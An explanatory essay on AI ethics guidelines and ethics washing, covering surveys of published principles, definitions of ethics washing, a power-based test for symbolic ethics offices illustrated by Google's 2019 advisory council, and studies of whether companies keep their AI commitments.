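# Ethics washing in AI, and the case for an ethics of "power to"

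## AI ethics guidelines and the complaints against them

AI ethics guidelines are published principles for developing and using artificial intelligence. Companies, ministries, international bodies, universities and campaign groups have issued hundreds of them since about 2016. A typical guideline lists a few values, such as transparency, fairness and privacy, with some explanation of what each requires of the people who build or buy AI systems. Very few guidelines are legally binding, and critics have doubted almost from the start that they do much good.

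Google's 2018 AI principles show how general such guidelines usually are. *Ethics guidelines will save us*, on the website AI Myths, quotes the first principle, in which Google said it would consider "a broad range of social and economic factors" and proceed where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. An engineer could accept this principle and still not know whether to release a given product.

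Lawyers class such documents as soft law, which is meant to guide conduct but isn't enforced by any court or regulator. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, puts professional guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and certification programmes in the same category. Marchant concedes that the lack of direct enforcement is a core weakness, but expects soft law to fill the gap in AI governance at least in the short term. Soft law can also be enforced indirectly. Marchant's example, in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, is stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who can show that they keep to agreed standards. This gives scientists a career reason to comply, but most AI guidelines have no comparable gatekeeper.

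Public bodies write soft law too. The best-known example is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that 193 countries have endorsed. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) classified 200 AI guidelines from 37 countries and found that 98% were soft law. Many of the issuers had no power to legislate, but even among the documents from governmental institutions, only 18.7% proposed binding rules.

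### How guidelines multiplied

Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues gathered, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. A team at Arizona State University counted soft law of every kind and found 634 AI programmes from 2001 to 2019. About 90% of them began in the last three years of that period, according to Tech Monitor. The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch opened a public list of guidelines in 2019. Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, put it at more than 160 guidelines, the overwhelming majority from Europe and the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) reached 173 entries, and the organisation has since stopped maintaining it. These totals are not independent, because Corrêa and colleagues used the AlgorithmWatch list as one of their two starting points.

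Corrêa and colleagues link the timing of the guidelines to a run of scandals. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. AI Myths raises the less flattering possibility that the enthusiasm and funding for ethical principles coincided with a fear that governments were about to regulate, though it admits that the cause is hard to establish. Both explanations fit the dates. Corrêa and colleagues also describe an industry that saw demands for regulation coming and quickly proposed its own rules, but they allow that many of the promises are "perhaps, genuine".

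A further wave of guidelines followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, Guy, Cox and colleagues (2026) collected 80 documents relevant to British professional life from 66 organisations, including universities, law firms, technology companies and United Nations bodies. All 80 were current in May 2024, and 62 dated from 2023 or later. That share somewhat overstates the increase, because the researchers collected only current policies and so missed older ones that had since been replaced. Binding law joined the guidelines in 2024, when the European Union adopted its AI Act.

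### What the surveys counted

Most later work cites a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They searched the web and existing lists until April 2019, found 84 documents in five languages, tagged every passage that expressed an ethical principle, and sorted the tags into eleven groups. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The least common were sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

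Solidarity in these texts mostly concerned work: a strong safety net for people whose jobs AI threatens, and some redistribution of the income from AI. This principle, which bears directly on who gains and who loses, was the rarest of the eleven. But the counts record only whether a document mentions a value, and much that bears on power was counted under other values. Jobin and colleagues classed the right to challenge a decision as justice. They classed a call in OpenAI's 2018 charter to minimise the concentration of power as "beneficence", the duty to do good. "Empowerment" was one of several terms they grouped under freedom and autonomy, a group that appeared in 34 documents.

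They also recorded who issued each document. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. One came from a federation of trade unions. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34, while African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. Corrêa and colleagues, with a sample more than twice as large, still found just one document from Africa and seven from Latin America. They suspect that part of the gap comes from the languages they could read and their narrow definition of a guideline. They also note that 17 African states already had data protection laws.

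In the newer count by Guy and colleagues, transparency again leads, appearing in 61 of 80 documents, ahead of privacy in 56. Empowerment appears in 13 and the displacement of workers in 4. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because Guy and colleagues kept many terms separate that Jobin and colleagues had merged, and used a sample that leans heavily towards Britain. Labour rights are also far less common than transparency in *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a statistical study of 200 guidelines from 2014 to 2022, appearing in 19.5% of the documents against 82.5%.

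Guy and colleagues also found that the vocabulary depends on the issuer. Inclusion or diversity came up in 15 of the 16 documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies, and human rights in 14, but both were uncommon among technology companies. Issuers that use the same word may still disagree about what it means. The word "fairness" in a guideline shows that its writers worry about unfair AI, but it doesn't define a fair system. Jobin and colleagues had already found in 2019 that issuers listed the same principles but differed on what each one meant, whom it concerned and how to carry it out.

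### Three complaints

Critics of AI ethics guidelines tend to conflate complaints about the issuers' motives, the guidelines' results, and their subject matter. These three complaints need to be considered separately, because evidence that would settle one may have no bearing on the others.

One complaint is that organisations publish principles insincerely, to look responsible or to persuade legislators to leave them alone. Critics usually call this ethics washing, which means signalling a commitment to ethics without acting on it. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's charge that some guidelines are "virtue-signalling" to delay regulation. Rodrigo Ochigame, whom AI Myths quotes, argued that the technology industry can accept voluntary principles or mild legal adjustments but opposes laws that would restrict or ban a technology, and that it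 sponsors talk of "ethical AI" because this serves its position. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Union's expert group on AI, accused the group itself of ethics washing over its guidelines. Motives are hard to observe, however. A company that publishes principles in the year of a scandal may be trying to avoid a law or may be ashamed of itself, and outsiders can't tell which from the document.

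One complaint is that guidelines have little effect after publication. Thilo Hagendorff analysed 22 major guidelines and asked whether such texts influence decisions in AI development. Hagendorff's answer was "No, most often not", on the grounds that ethics has no means of enforcing its own claims. Only ten of the 160-odd guidelines on AlgorithmWatch's list contained concrete proposals for enforcement, according to CEPIS's *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*. More recently, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) drew on the public disclosures of 2,972 companies. Of these, 43.7% described an AI strategy, while 13% reported aligning it with any formal governance framework. Over half of the 13% named the EU's AI Act, which is a law rather than a guideline. Companies may do more than they report, so the figures show a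 gap in disclosure and only suggest one in practice.

Whether a guideline is sincere does not determine whether it works. Surveys cited in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* find that AI developers generally understand at least some of the ethical implications of their work but feel pressure to put performance and innovation first, so even a sincere guideline may change nothing. A guideline published cynically may still have real effects, because employees, campaigners and academics can hold the company to it. AlgorithmWatch makes this point in the guidelines' favour, but insists that it is up to an organisation with no mechanism for governing its own promises to prove that it means them.

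The complaint about power is that guidelines, even when they are honest and closely followed, address how AI systems should behave but not who controls them or who is subject to them. In response to Google's weighing of benefits and risks, AI Myths asks who would benefit and who would be harmed. Google does the weighing itself, and it need not consult the people who would be harmed.

Suppose a company sells a city a system that scores welfare claimants on their likelihood of fraud. A high score suspends payment until a caseworker has investigated. The company has an ethics guideline, which its managers believe in and its staff follow. The staff check that the error rate is no worse for one ethnic group than for another, explain each score in plain language, keep the data secure, and pay for an officer who hears appeals. The complaints of insincerity and ineffectiveness are both false for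 this company.

The claimants are still in much the same position. City officials and the company decided to score people on benefits, chose to look for fraud rather than, say, for families missing money they were entitled to, and set the score at which payments stop. A claimant who objects cannot leave the system without giving up the income she lives on. She may well receive an accurate score and a courteous explanation of it, but she had no part in deciding whether claimants should be scored.

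There are fair replies to this. The city council may be elected, in which case claimants had a vote like everybody else, and someone has to look after public money. A defender of guidelines could add that a fuller guideline would have required the company to consult claimants before it built anything, since Guy and colleagues found the term "stakeholders" in more than half of their documents. The example therefore does not prove that the scoring is wrong or that no guideline could address the problem. It does show that better conduct by the company would not answer the complaint about power. Outsiders can ask for proof if they suspect insincerity, or for audits and penalties if guidelines are ineffective. But a claimant with no say over the scoring needs a way to get one, and even a perfectly audited system might not give her that.

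"Power over" is a relation in which one party, or a social structure, controls or constrains what others do. "Power to" is the ability of a person or group to bring about outcomes. The city and its supplier have "power over" the claimant when they can stop her payments. She has "power to" when she can get the money she is legally owed, or join with other claimants and get the scoring rule changed.

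In *Power and inequalities*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*, Anaïs Resseguier (2023) bases a proposal for AI ethics on this distinction. The chapter starts from the complaint that AI ethics is ineffective and attributes much of the problem to mainstream ethics' systematic neglect of power relations and structures of inequality. One part of the proposal keeps ethics as soft law that limits abuses of power over people, and places it within institutions that have mechanisms to ensure compliance, as research ethics processes do. The other part is an ethics that promotes people's power to act. Resseguier describes this ethics as a "constantly renewed attention and attitude", which no finished list of principles could supply.

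## Ethics washing: what it is and how to recognise it

Resseguier's complaint about power is easy to confuse with the more familiar accusation of ethics washing. Critics sometimes apply that term to any ethics document they distrust. The strict definition covers something an outsider can check, but it leaves out some of what critics of AI companies object to.

### Where the term comes from

The biologist Jay Westerveld coined the word "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked their guests to reuse towels. Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, explain that the hotels talked about saving water without mentioning that they also saved money on laundry. Reusing towels does save water, but the hotels misled guests about why they were asking.

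"Ethics washing" came into use in 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, traces the term to a talk by Chris Marsden in Cambridge that May. Wagner worried more about lawmaking than about false advertising. Policymakers agreed that they had to do something about new technology but not on what to do, and "ethics" offered them an easy alternative to regulation. Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

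Wagner sees public bodies making the same substitution. In 2018 the European Commission announced that it would base voluntary AI guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why the Commission didn't simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. Nobody could go to court over a breach of the guidelines. The Commission threatened stricter rules but didn't specify what would trigger them. Wagner calls the result "potential fundamental rights", which the Commission would probably enforce only after companies had violated them often and in public.

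*Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024) credits Thomas Metzinger with much of the term's popularity. Metzinger attacked the EU guidelines in a German newspaper in April 2019 because he thought industry had dominated their drafting. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes his central charge, that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" and so delays effective regulation. Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. Both judgements can be right, because guidelines can be better than the alternatives and still help companies delay regulation.

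### Intention and behaviour

Metzinger's charge is about what companies are trying to achieve. Other writers use the term for a gap between words and conduct, whatever the reason. In 2025 Justin Biddle, John Nelson and Olajide Olugbade, a philosopher and two science policy researchers, tried to sort out these usages. They searched a large academic database and found only 20 documents in English with the term in the title, abstract or keywords as of April 2024. Fifteen of these defined it, and the definitions fitted one schema, in which an organisation sends a signal about ethics that its intentions or behaviour don't sufficiently match.

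The signal may be an advertising campaign, a set of principles or a well-publicised appointment of ethics experts. Definitions differ on what else is needed for it to count as ethics washing. Some require an intention to gain good publicity or hold off regulation. Others look at behaviour, and require that the organisation exaggerates its record or fails to meet its stated commitments. Some combine the two.

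Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing by behaviour alone. They don't object to talking about intentions, but they want a definition that a journalist or a regulator can apply from outside, where only behaviour can be observed. Their definition is also neutral between ethical theories, because an investigator has to decide only whether a company acts in line with its principles, not whether those principles are right.

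Suppose a company publishes strict privacy principles solely to defeat a privacy bill, and then follows every one of them. On an intention-based account this is ethics washing, and a leaked memo could prove it. On the behavioural account it isn't, because the company did what it said. Now suppose a company sincerely intends to follow its principles but is too disorganised to do so. Using the behavioural account, a critic can establish a mismatch by comparing the principles with the products, but can't establish that anybody was dishonest. Evidence of a broken commitment isn't enough to conclude that the company never meant it.

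A dispute in Munich shows how the two accounts differ. In 2019 the Technical University of Munich accepted $7.5 million from Facebook for a research centre on AI ethics. Metzinger, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), said that nobody believed the initiative was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, told the magazine that even if one questions a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome". This fairly answers the accusation of insincerity, but it doesn't clear Facebook of ethics washing. If the centre delayed regulation, the delay was an outcome too, whether or not Facebook intended it. And the centre could produce excellent research while Facebook's own products fell short of what the gift suggested about the company.

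The behavioural account's weakness is the word "sufficiently". A company might promise an ethical review of every system it releases and then review 95 out of 100. Most people would forgive it if the other five were minor updates, but not if they were its most profitable products. Biddle and colleagues explicitly leave aside the question of what counts as sufficient alignment. Their definition works well for gross mismatches, but in closer cases two careful investigators could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the company was ethics washing.

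### What ethics washing is not

Seele and Schultz collect several terms that writers use more or less interchangeably with ethics washing, including "machinewashing", "ethics theatre" and "bluewashing". Participation washing is a special case in which an organisation consults people for show, to signal that it is listening. Some critics have gone on to dismiss ethics as such. Bietti (2020) calls this ethics bashing in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*.

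Ethics shopping is a different fault. In a definition that Seele and Schultz reproduce, the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes it as choosing principles that already fit what an organisation does, to justify its conduct after the fact. This is easy because there are so many guidelines to choose from. A company that chooses its principles this way already follows them, so on the behavioural account it isn't ethics washing unless it also claims that the principles made it change.

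Hypocrisy usually implies knowing that one's words and actions don't match, and it needs an audience of no more than one other person. On the behavioural account, ethics washing requires a signal but not this knowledge, so an organisation can do it even if none of its staff are hypocrites.

This makes sincere failure hard to classify. If a company pledges to remove a bias from its software, tries hard and fails, its behaviour doesn't match its signal, yet few people would accuse it of washing. A sensible way to tell sincere failure from washing is to watch what the company does once it knows it has failed. Publishing the failure and correcting its advertising ends the mismatch, but if it keeps advertising fair software, its good intentions no longer excuse it. For a similar purpose, Biddle and colleagues propose that an organisation that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer critical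 questions about them. If it refuses or replies with marketing material, outsiders have a reason to suspect washing. They can be wrong, since a company may take ethics seriously and still be bad at responding to enquiries.

Open disregard for ethics isn't ethics washing either. A company that sells surveillance tools to anyone who pays, and has never claimed to care who its customers are, has made no ethical claims that its conduct could contradict. It may do far more harm than a company with an inflated ethics page. Calling something ethics washing means saying that it misrepresents an organisation, which doesn't settle how bad the organisation is.

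### A test for symbolic ethics offices

Publishing principles on a website takes little effort, so companies that want to look serious often also set up an ethics office, a unit meant to bring the organisation's work into line with ethical values. Microsoft has an Office of Responsible AI, and Salesforce an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. Biddle and colleagues focus on these offices because they think ethics washing is commonly done through offices that exist only for show. They call an office "merely symbolic" if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't change what the organisation does. This can be true of an office even if its members are sincere and their advice is excellent.

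Their test is whether the office has power within the organisation. They understand power as the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise have done. Their criteria come from a theory of organisations that David Hickson and four colleagues published in 1971, in which a department has power when other departments depend on it. An office must meet three conditions to have power, and one that meets all of them to some degree has some power.

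The office must cope with uncertainty that matters to the organisation. When engineers start work on an AI system, nobody knows exactly how it will affect the people subject to it, or how customers and regulators will react. An ethics office copes with this uncertainty if it influences decisions about what to build and release. Writing reports is not enough if the people making those decisions never use them.

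The office must also be hard to replace. Its members need to know enough ethics to recognise a moral problem and enough about AI to find the technical choice that causes it, and they have to get on with engineers who are in a hurry to publish or sell. If the legal department or a hired consultant could do the same work, the organisation loses little by dropping the office.

Finally, the office must be central: its work must connect with that of other departments, and the organisation's main business must suffer quickly if the office stops. Unlike an office that runs an annual lecture, one that must approve each product before release is central, because closing it would delay releases until somebody changed the rule.

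To apply the test, an investigator could ask a company the questions that Biddle and colleagues suggest, or try to answer them from its records. The most informative question is probably whether the office has the right to refuse a project, and whether it has ever done so.

The test is open to an objection from each side. Biddle and colleagues consider a powerless office that only puts up posters about social responsibility. They grant that a poster might lead a researcher to think about a risk that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but they still call such an office merely performative. This seems to conflict with their own definition, since an office that changes what researchers do isn't wholly symbolic. It would be safer to treat a lack of power as strong evidence that an office is symbolic than as proof.

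Conversely, an organisation might depend heavily on an office that never improves anything. Suppose large customers refuse to buy AI systems without an ethics certificate, and only one small department knows how to produce the paperwork. The department copes with an uncertainty, nobody else can do its job, and sales stop if it closes, so it could meet all three conditions without changing any product. Biddle and colleagues can reply that this isn't a genuine ethics office, and their list of questions does ask about that separately. But an investigator who skipped those questions could conclude that the department is ethical because it is indispensable.

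They also accept that an organisation can be ethics washing even if its ethics office has real power. The office may be too small for the company it is supposed to watch, or it may enforce the rules except when a deadline is close. Managers may also capture it, so that it protects research subjects in one case and covers up misconduct in another. In each of these cases, the organisation is washing if it advertises more than the office delivers.

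### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, including a behavioural economist, a former American diplomat and Floridi. The council was to meet four times that year to consider hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as face recognition. Google planned to publish a report on the discussions.

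Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* reports that nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her over views that critics considered hostile to gay and transgender people and to immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

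Biddle and colleagues use the council as their main example of a symbolic office. The label is slightly inexact because the council sat outside the company, but the three conditions still apply.

They say that the council did not appear to be coping with uncertainty. But Bryson (2019), one of its members, writes in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that members expected to spend an entire day of the first meeting on a "stress test" of a proposed policy on face recognition, and that people at Google seemed profoundly disturbed by what the technology could do. So Google was uncertain and meant to share that uncertainty with the council. However, its product teams were free to ignore the council's recommendations, and nobody can now know whether they would have listened.

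The council was fairly easy to replace. 9to5Google (2019) reported that Google already had a "responsible innovation team" for initial assessments, with senior experts and a council of executives above it for the hardest issues. Outsiders could add some independence that employees can't, but Google didn't need these eight people for that. In its closing note, the company said it would find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

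The council was also far from central. The announcement did not require any project to wait for the council's approval. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that four meetings in a year were unlikely to change the course of research or product development. The council's design is much better evidence of this than the lack of visible disruption when Google closed it, because almost any committee would look dispensable before its first meeting.

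An office must meet all three conditions, so the council fails the test even if Bryson is right about the face recognition policy. Whether Google was ethics washing is less clear. Biddle and colleagues don't claim that every organisation with a powerless office is washing, and the answer depends on what Google signalled. Walker wrote that the council would provide diverse perspectives "to inform our work" and did not offer it a veto. Readers who took this literally would have expected advice, which is what Google had asked for. The accusation of washing depends on reading the announcement to mean that outsiders would hold Google to its principles.

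The employees who signed the petition had no formal role in Google's AI ethics, yet they changed the company's plans within days. This fits the account by Biddle and colleagues, who say an ethics office might get its power from customers and the public, from governments, or from people the organisation needs to keep. Skilled engineers belong to the last group. But the employees had asked Google to remove one member of the council, not to end it, and they did not use their influence to get a stronger one.

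### Three firms that may not be washing

In 2025 Google openly withdrew its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A firm that does this stops signalling the commitment, so on the behavioural account nothing it builds afterwards counts as ethics washing over that pledge. It may have been washing earlier, if it began the forbidden work while the pledge still stood. On an intention-based account, it could have been washing even before that work began, if its managers only ever meant to keep the pledge until public anger passed, but that would require evidence of their intentions. Withdrawing a pledge openly may leave outsiders worse off, because they can no longer hold the firm to it.

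A firm with a very weak pledge might promise to "consider" the social effects of its products, and keep that promise by having a manager think about them for ten minutes before approving each launch. One could argue that the firm still misleads people if it uses the pledge to advertise responsible AI, because the advertisements imply that the pledge requires some sacrifice. This is often true, but not of a firm whose advertising is as modest as its promise.

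Wagner's six minimum criteria for taking an ethical commitment seriously are a better tool for this case. An organisation should involve the relevant outsiders early and regularly, submit to independent external oversight, and explain how and why it makes its decisions. It should also be able to justify the values it has chosen, avoid substituting ethics for human rights, and say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. The firm with the ten-minute review would fail most of these. But a critic who applies them is objecting that the pledge is poor, and so has to defend a view about what a good pledge contains, which the behavioural account was designed to avoid.

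The third firm makes software that sorts job applications. It pledges to test the software for bias, explain each rejection and let a person review any decision on request, and it keeps these pledges scrupulously. Employers like the product, and after some years most large employers in a region use it, so applicants it ranks low have few other places to apply. The firm now decides, for many people, what counts as a promising career. It has broken no promise and exaggerated nothing. It also wouldn't be guilty of ethics washing under a definition based on intention, since its managers may sincerely want to make hiring fairer.

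The verdict would change if the firm had made a pledge about power. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, committed the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". A company that made such a pledge and then sold AI to a customer who used it to concentrate power unduly could be accused of ethics washing in the ordinary sense. Few guidelines include such a specific pledge, so an investigator who only compares firms' conduct with their pledges will usually miss a growth in control.

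Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026) warns against putting all the blame on the firm, which critics may be tempted to do when they turn from its honesty to its power. Harcourt, the interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, condemns ethics washing and compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. But Harcourt also thinks that people flatter themselves when they blame bad AI and treat themselves as innocent, and calls this "us-washing". Harcourt's example is a notice taped to the back of a station cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change. Harcourt argues that a society that already ordered people to be friendly by rote should not be surprised that it went on to build chatbots that offer condolences. Harcourt also blames consumers, because they want these things.

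This applies to the hiring firm too. It gained its position because employers bought its software to save time, and some applicants may have been glad of a quick answer. But Harcourt's "we" groups together people who had very different choices. An employer could have bought another product or read the applications, while an applicant who needed work had to accept whatever the employer used. Sharing out the blame more fairly also doesn't reduce the firm's control. A critic who objects to that control needs to explain why one firm should not decide who gets an interview across a whole region, even if it decides honestly and well.

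## Whether guidelines change what companies do

The imagined hiring firm kept every pledge it made. Critics who call guidelines ineffective doubt that many real firms do, or think that keeping such pledges changes very little. Munn (2022), blunter than most, argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that AI principles do nothing meaningful to reduce AI's racial, social and environmental damage because they are meaningless, isolated and toothless.

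### Munn's charge and the case for guidelines

Munn calls the principles "meaningless" because their key words are too open to rule anything out. Under one set of principles, from Montreal, AI should promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures". But the computing that helps people talk and trade also produces carbon emissions that harm other creatures, and the principle includes no guidance on that conflict. Oil and gas companies can present their use of AI as a contribution to sustainability. So a firm can define "justice" or "benefit" to fit a product it has already designed, and doesn't even need to go ethics shopping among rival guidelines.

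Munn calls the principles "isolated" because they end up in an industry with a record of sexism and racism, whose engineers come from computing degrees that leave ethics to the last few sessions, if time allows. In Munn's view, when these engineers disregard ethical norms, it is mostly because the norms never come up, not out of defiance. A code that covers only the finished product comes too late to change that.

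"Toothless" means both that nobody punishes a company for breaking its principles and that the principles seldom conflict with how the company makes money. Munn also calls the work on principles dangerous because it uses money and expertise that could go to something better. The article gives no figures for this, and a company that stopped writing principles might not spend the savings on audits.

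The charge of vagueness is the easiest to answer, because some vagueness is useful. Suppose that people in one group default on loans more often than people in another, and that a bank's model predicts defaults imperfectly. The bank can make a given score mean the same risk in both groups, or it can wrongly predict default and wrongly predict repayment at the same rates in both groups, but it can't do both. Which matters more depends on the case, so a guideline that required one measure of fairness for every product would sometimes require the wrong one. A better guideline names the value, then requires developers to choose a measure, explain the choice and disclose it to the people who use the system. An outsider can check whether they did so. But the developer still makes the choice, so this kind of guideline doesn't give a welfare claimant a say in it.

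Defenders of guidelines can also point out that every document depends on laws, customers and certification schemes for enforcement, and that a guideline can give them something definite to enforce. For many products, manufacturers apply the European CE mark on the basis of their own declaration, and they are legally liable if it is false. A company could make its AI principles binding in a similar way. Munn's own remedies include consulting the groups that AI harms most, auditing systems and making somebody accountable for them, and many guidelines already contain all three.

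This last point also supports Munn's criticism. If the guidelines already contain the remedies and the harms continue, then the wording was never the problem. The defence shows that many people have written good guidelines, but Munn's charge is mainly about what happens afterwards, and assessing it requires evidence from inside companies.

### An experiment and some interviews

Munn relies partly on an experiment that is older than most AI guidelines. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they were a company's new lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, with a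 short version of the code and a link to the full text. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone worked through 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online, and either picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't have it.

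This is weaker evidence than Munn suggests. The comparison group also got a moral prompt, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics. It also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could have missed a shift of 20 percentage points in the answers to a dilemma. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. The reasonable conclusion is that showing developers a code once is unlikely to transform their decisions, which few defenders of guidelines would dispute.

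Recognising the Volkswagen story was the one thing that seemed to matter in McNamara and colleagues' study. None of the nineteen students who recognised it would write the cheating software, a significant difference from the other students. But the students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow that kind of news may be more careful to begin with.

A code might have more effect in a company that employs people to apply it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on ethics, mostly inside technology companies. The researchers had approached more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers, so the sample leaves out people whose employers were the most guarded. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

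Most of the ethics staff said that engineers and managers were friendly and wanted to help. But help was harder to get when it took time or money, because product managers controlled both and had launch dates to meet. A former engineer, whom the researchers call Morgan, said that no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Companies also rewarded what they could count, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern called James had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and never saw any that was strong enough. James also had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they depended on personal relationships, and constant reorganisation of this kind broke those up.

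Some ethics staff got results anyway. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams build a better product. Several said that they could change a design if a team consulted them early, but that most teams came just before launch. Whether a problem got fixed depended on who happened to be on the product team. Ali and colleagues call it "decoupling" when a company's formal policy, its daily practice and the outcomes no longer match. They think "ethics washing" is too simple a description, since the ethics staff were sincere and sometimes effective.

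The burden of this fell on individuals. A man called Dave left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics because he expected to have to become a whistleblower one day and saw no protection for whistleblowers. Several interviewees said that the pressure was worse for colleagues from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed. The study includes few managers, who might tell these stories differently. One director said that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

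### What has changed since 2023

Both studies are now dated. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025, and finds real progress over that time. In the early studies, a few concerned individuals tested for bias when they could, often after a public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs, routine fairness tests, internal audits and compulsory checklists. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Munn's description of engineers who never encounter an ethical question no longer fits these firms.

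Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers, including recent ones, report that companies give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff say they have too few people and too little time, and some worry that their own checks have become box-ticking. Start-ups do worse than large companies. When firms involve users, they usually do so late, to find faults in a system whose main features are already settled.

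The review can't show that guidelines caused the improvement. Most of the 161 studies are interviews, and only two ran a controlled experiment. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which has an interest in the answer, though the review doesn't flatter industry. Its findings suggest that law contributed much of the improvement. Staff who seek money for ethics often get it by citing regulation, including rules that aren't yet in force. In four surveys, practitioners ranked privacy, which European law has regulated strictly since 2018, as the top ethical concern.

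But law isn't sufficient either. Deng and colleagues cite studies of finance, recruitment and health care, which all have laws on discrimination or privacy. The studies found firms that formally required fairness testing but didn't assign it to anyone with the right skills. Law and guidelines can also work together, because a company that has already turned its principles into a procedure will find it easier to comply when a law arrives.

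### Scoring companies against their promises

Anonymous interviews can't show whether a particular company kept its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out for 16 companies. Fifteen had signed eight commitments in 2023, on matters such as testing models before release, reporting their limitations and labelling AI-generated images, and Apple signed in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreeing about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

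The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Eleven companies scored nothing for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports. Just two companies, Google and Inflection, showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

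A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, so the 53% figure can't be read as the share of promises kept. Seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a firm may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta therefore earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

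The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models could do, but a company that sells a model wants to advertise what the model can do anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The members may have learned from one another, or large developers may have more people to write reports. The study does establish a fault in the design of the commitments. The White House got companies to make public promises without setting up a way for the public to check them.

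Another approach is to study a company's public language. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched what OpenAI had published between December 2015 and July 2025. A word beginning with "ethic" appeared in 16 of 424 articles on the company's website and in 31 of 180 research publications. In 2024 the website articles used "safe" and related words 687 times and "ethics" seven times. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. The web article that used the word most announced a new compliance chief, whose previous job title included it.

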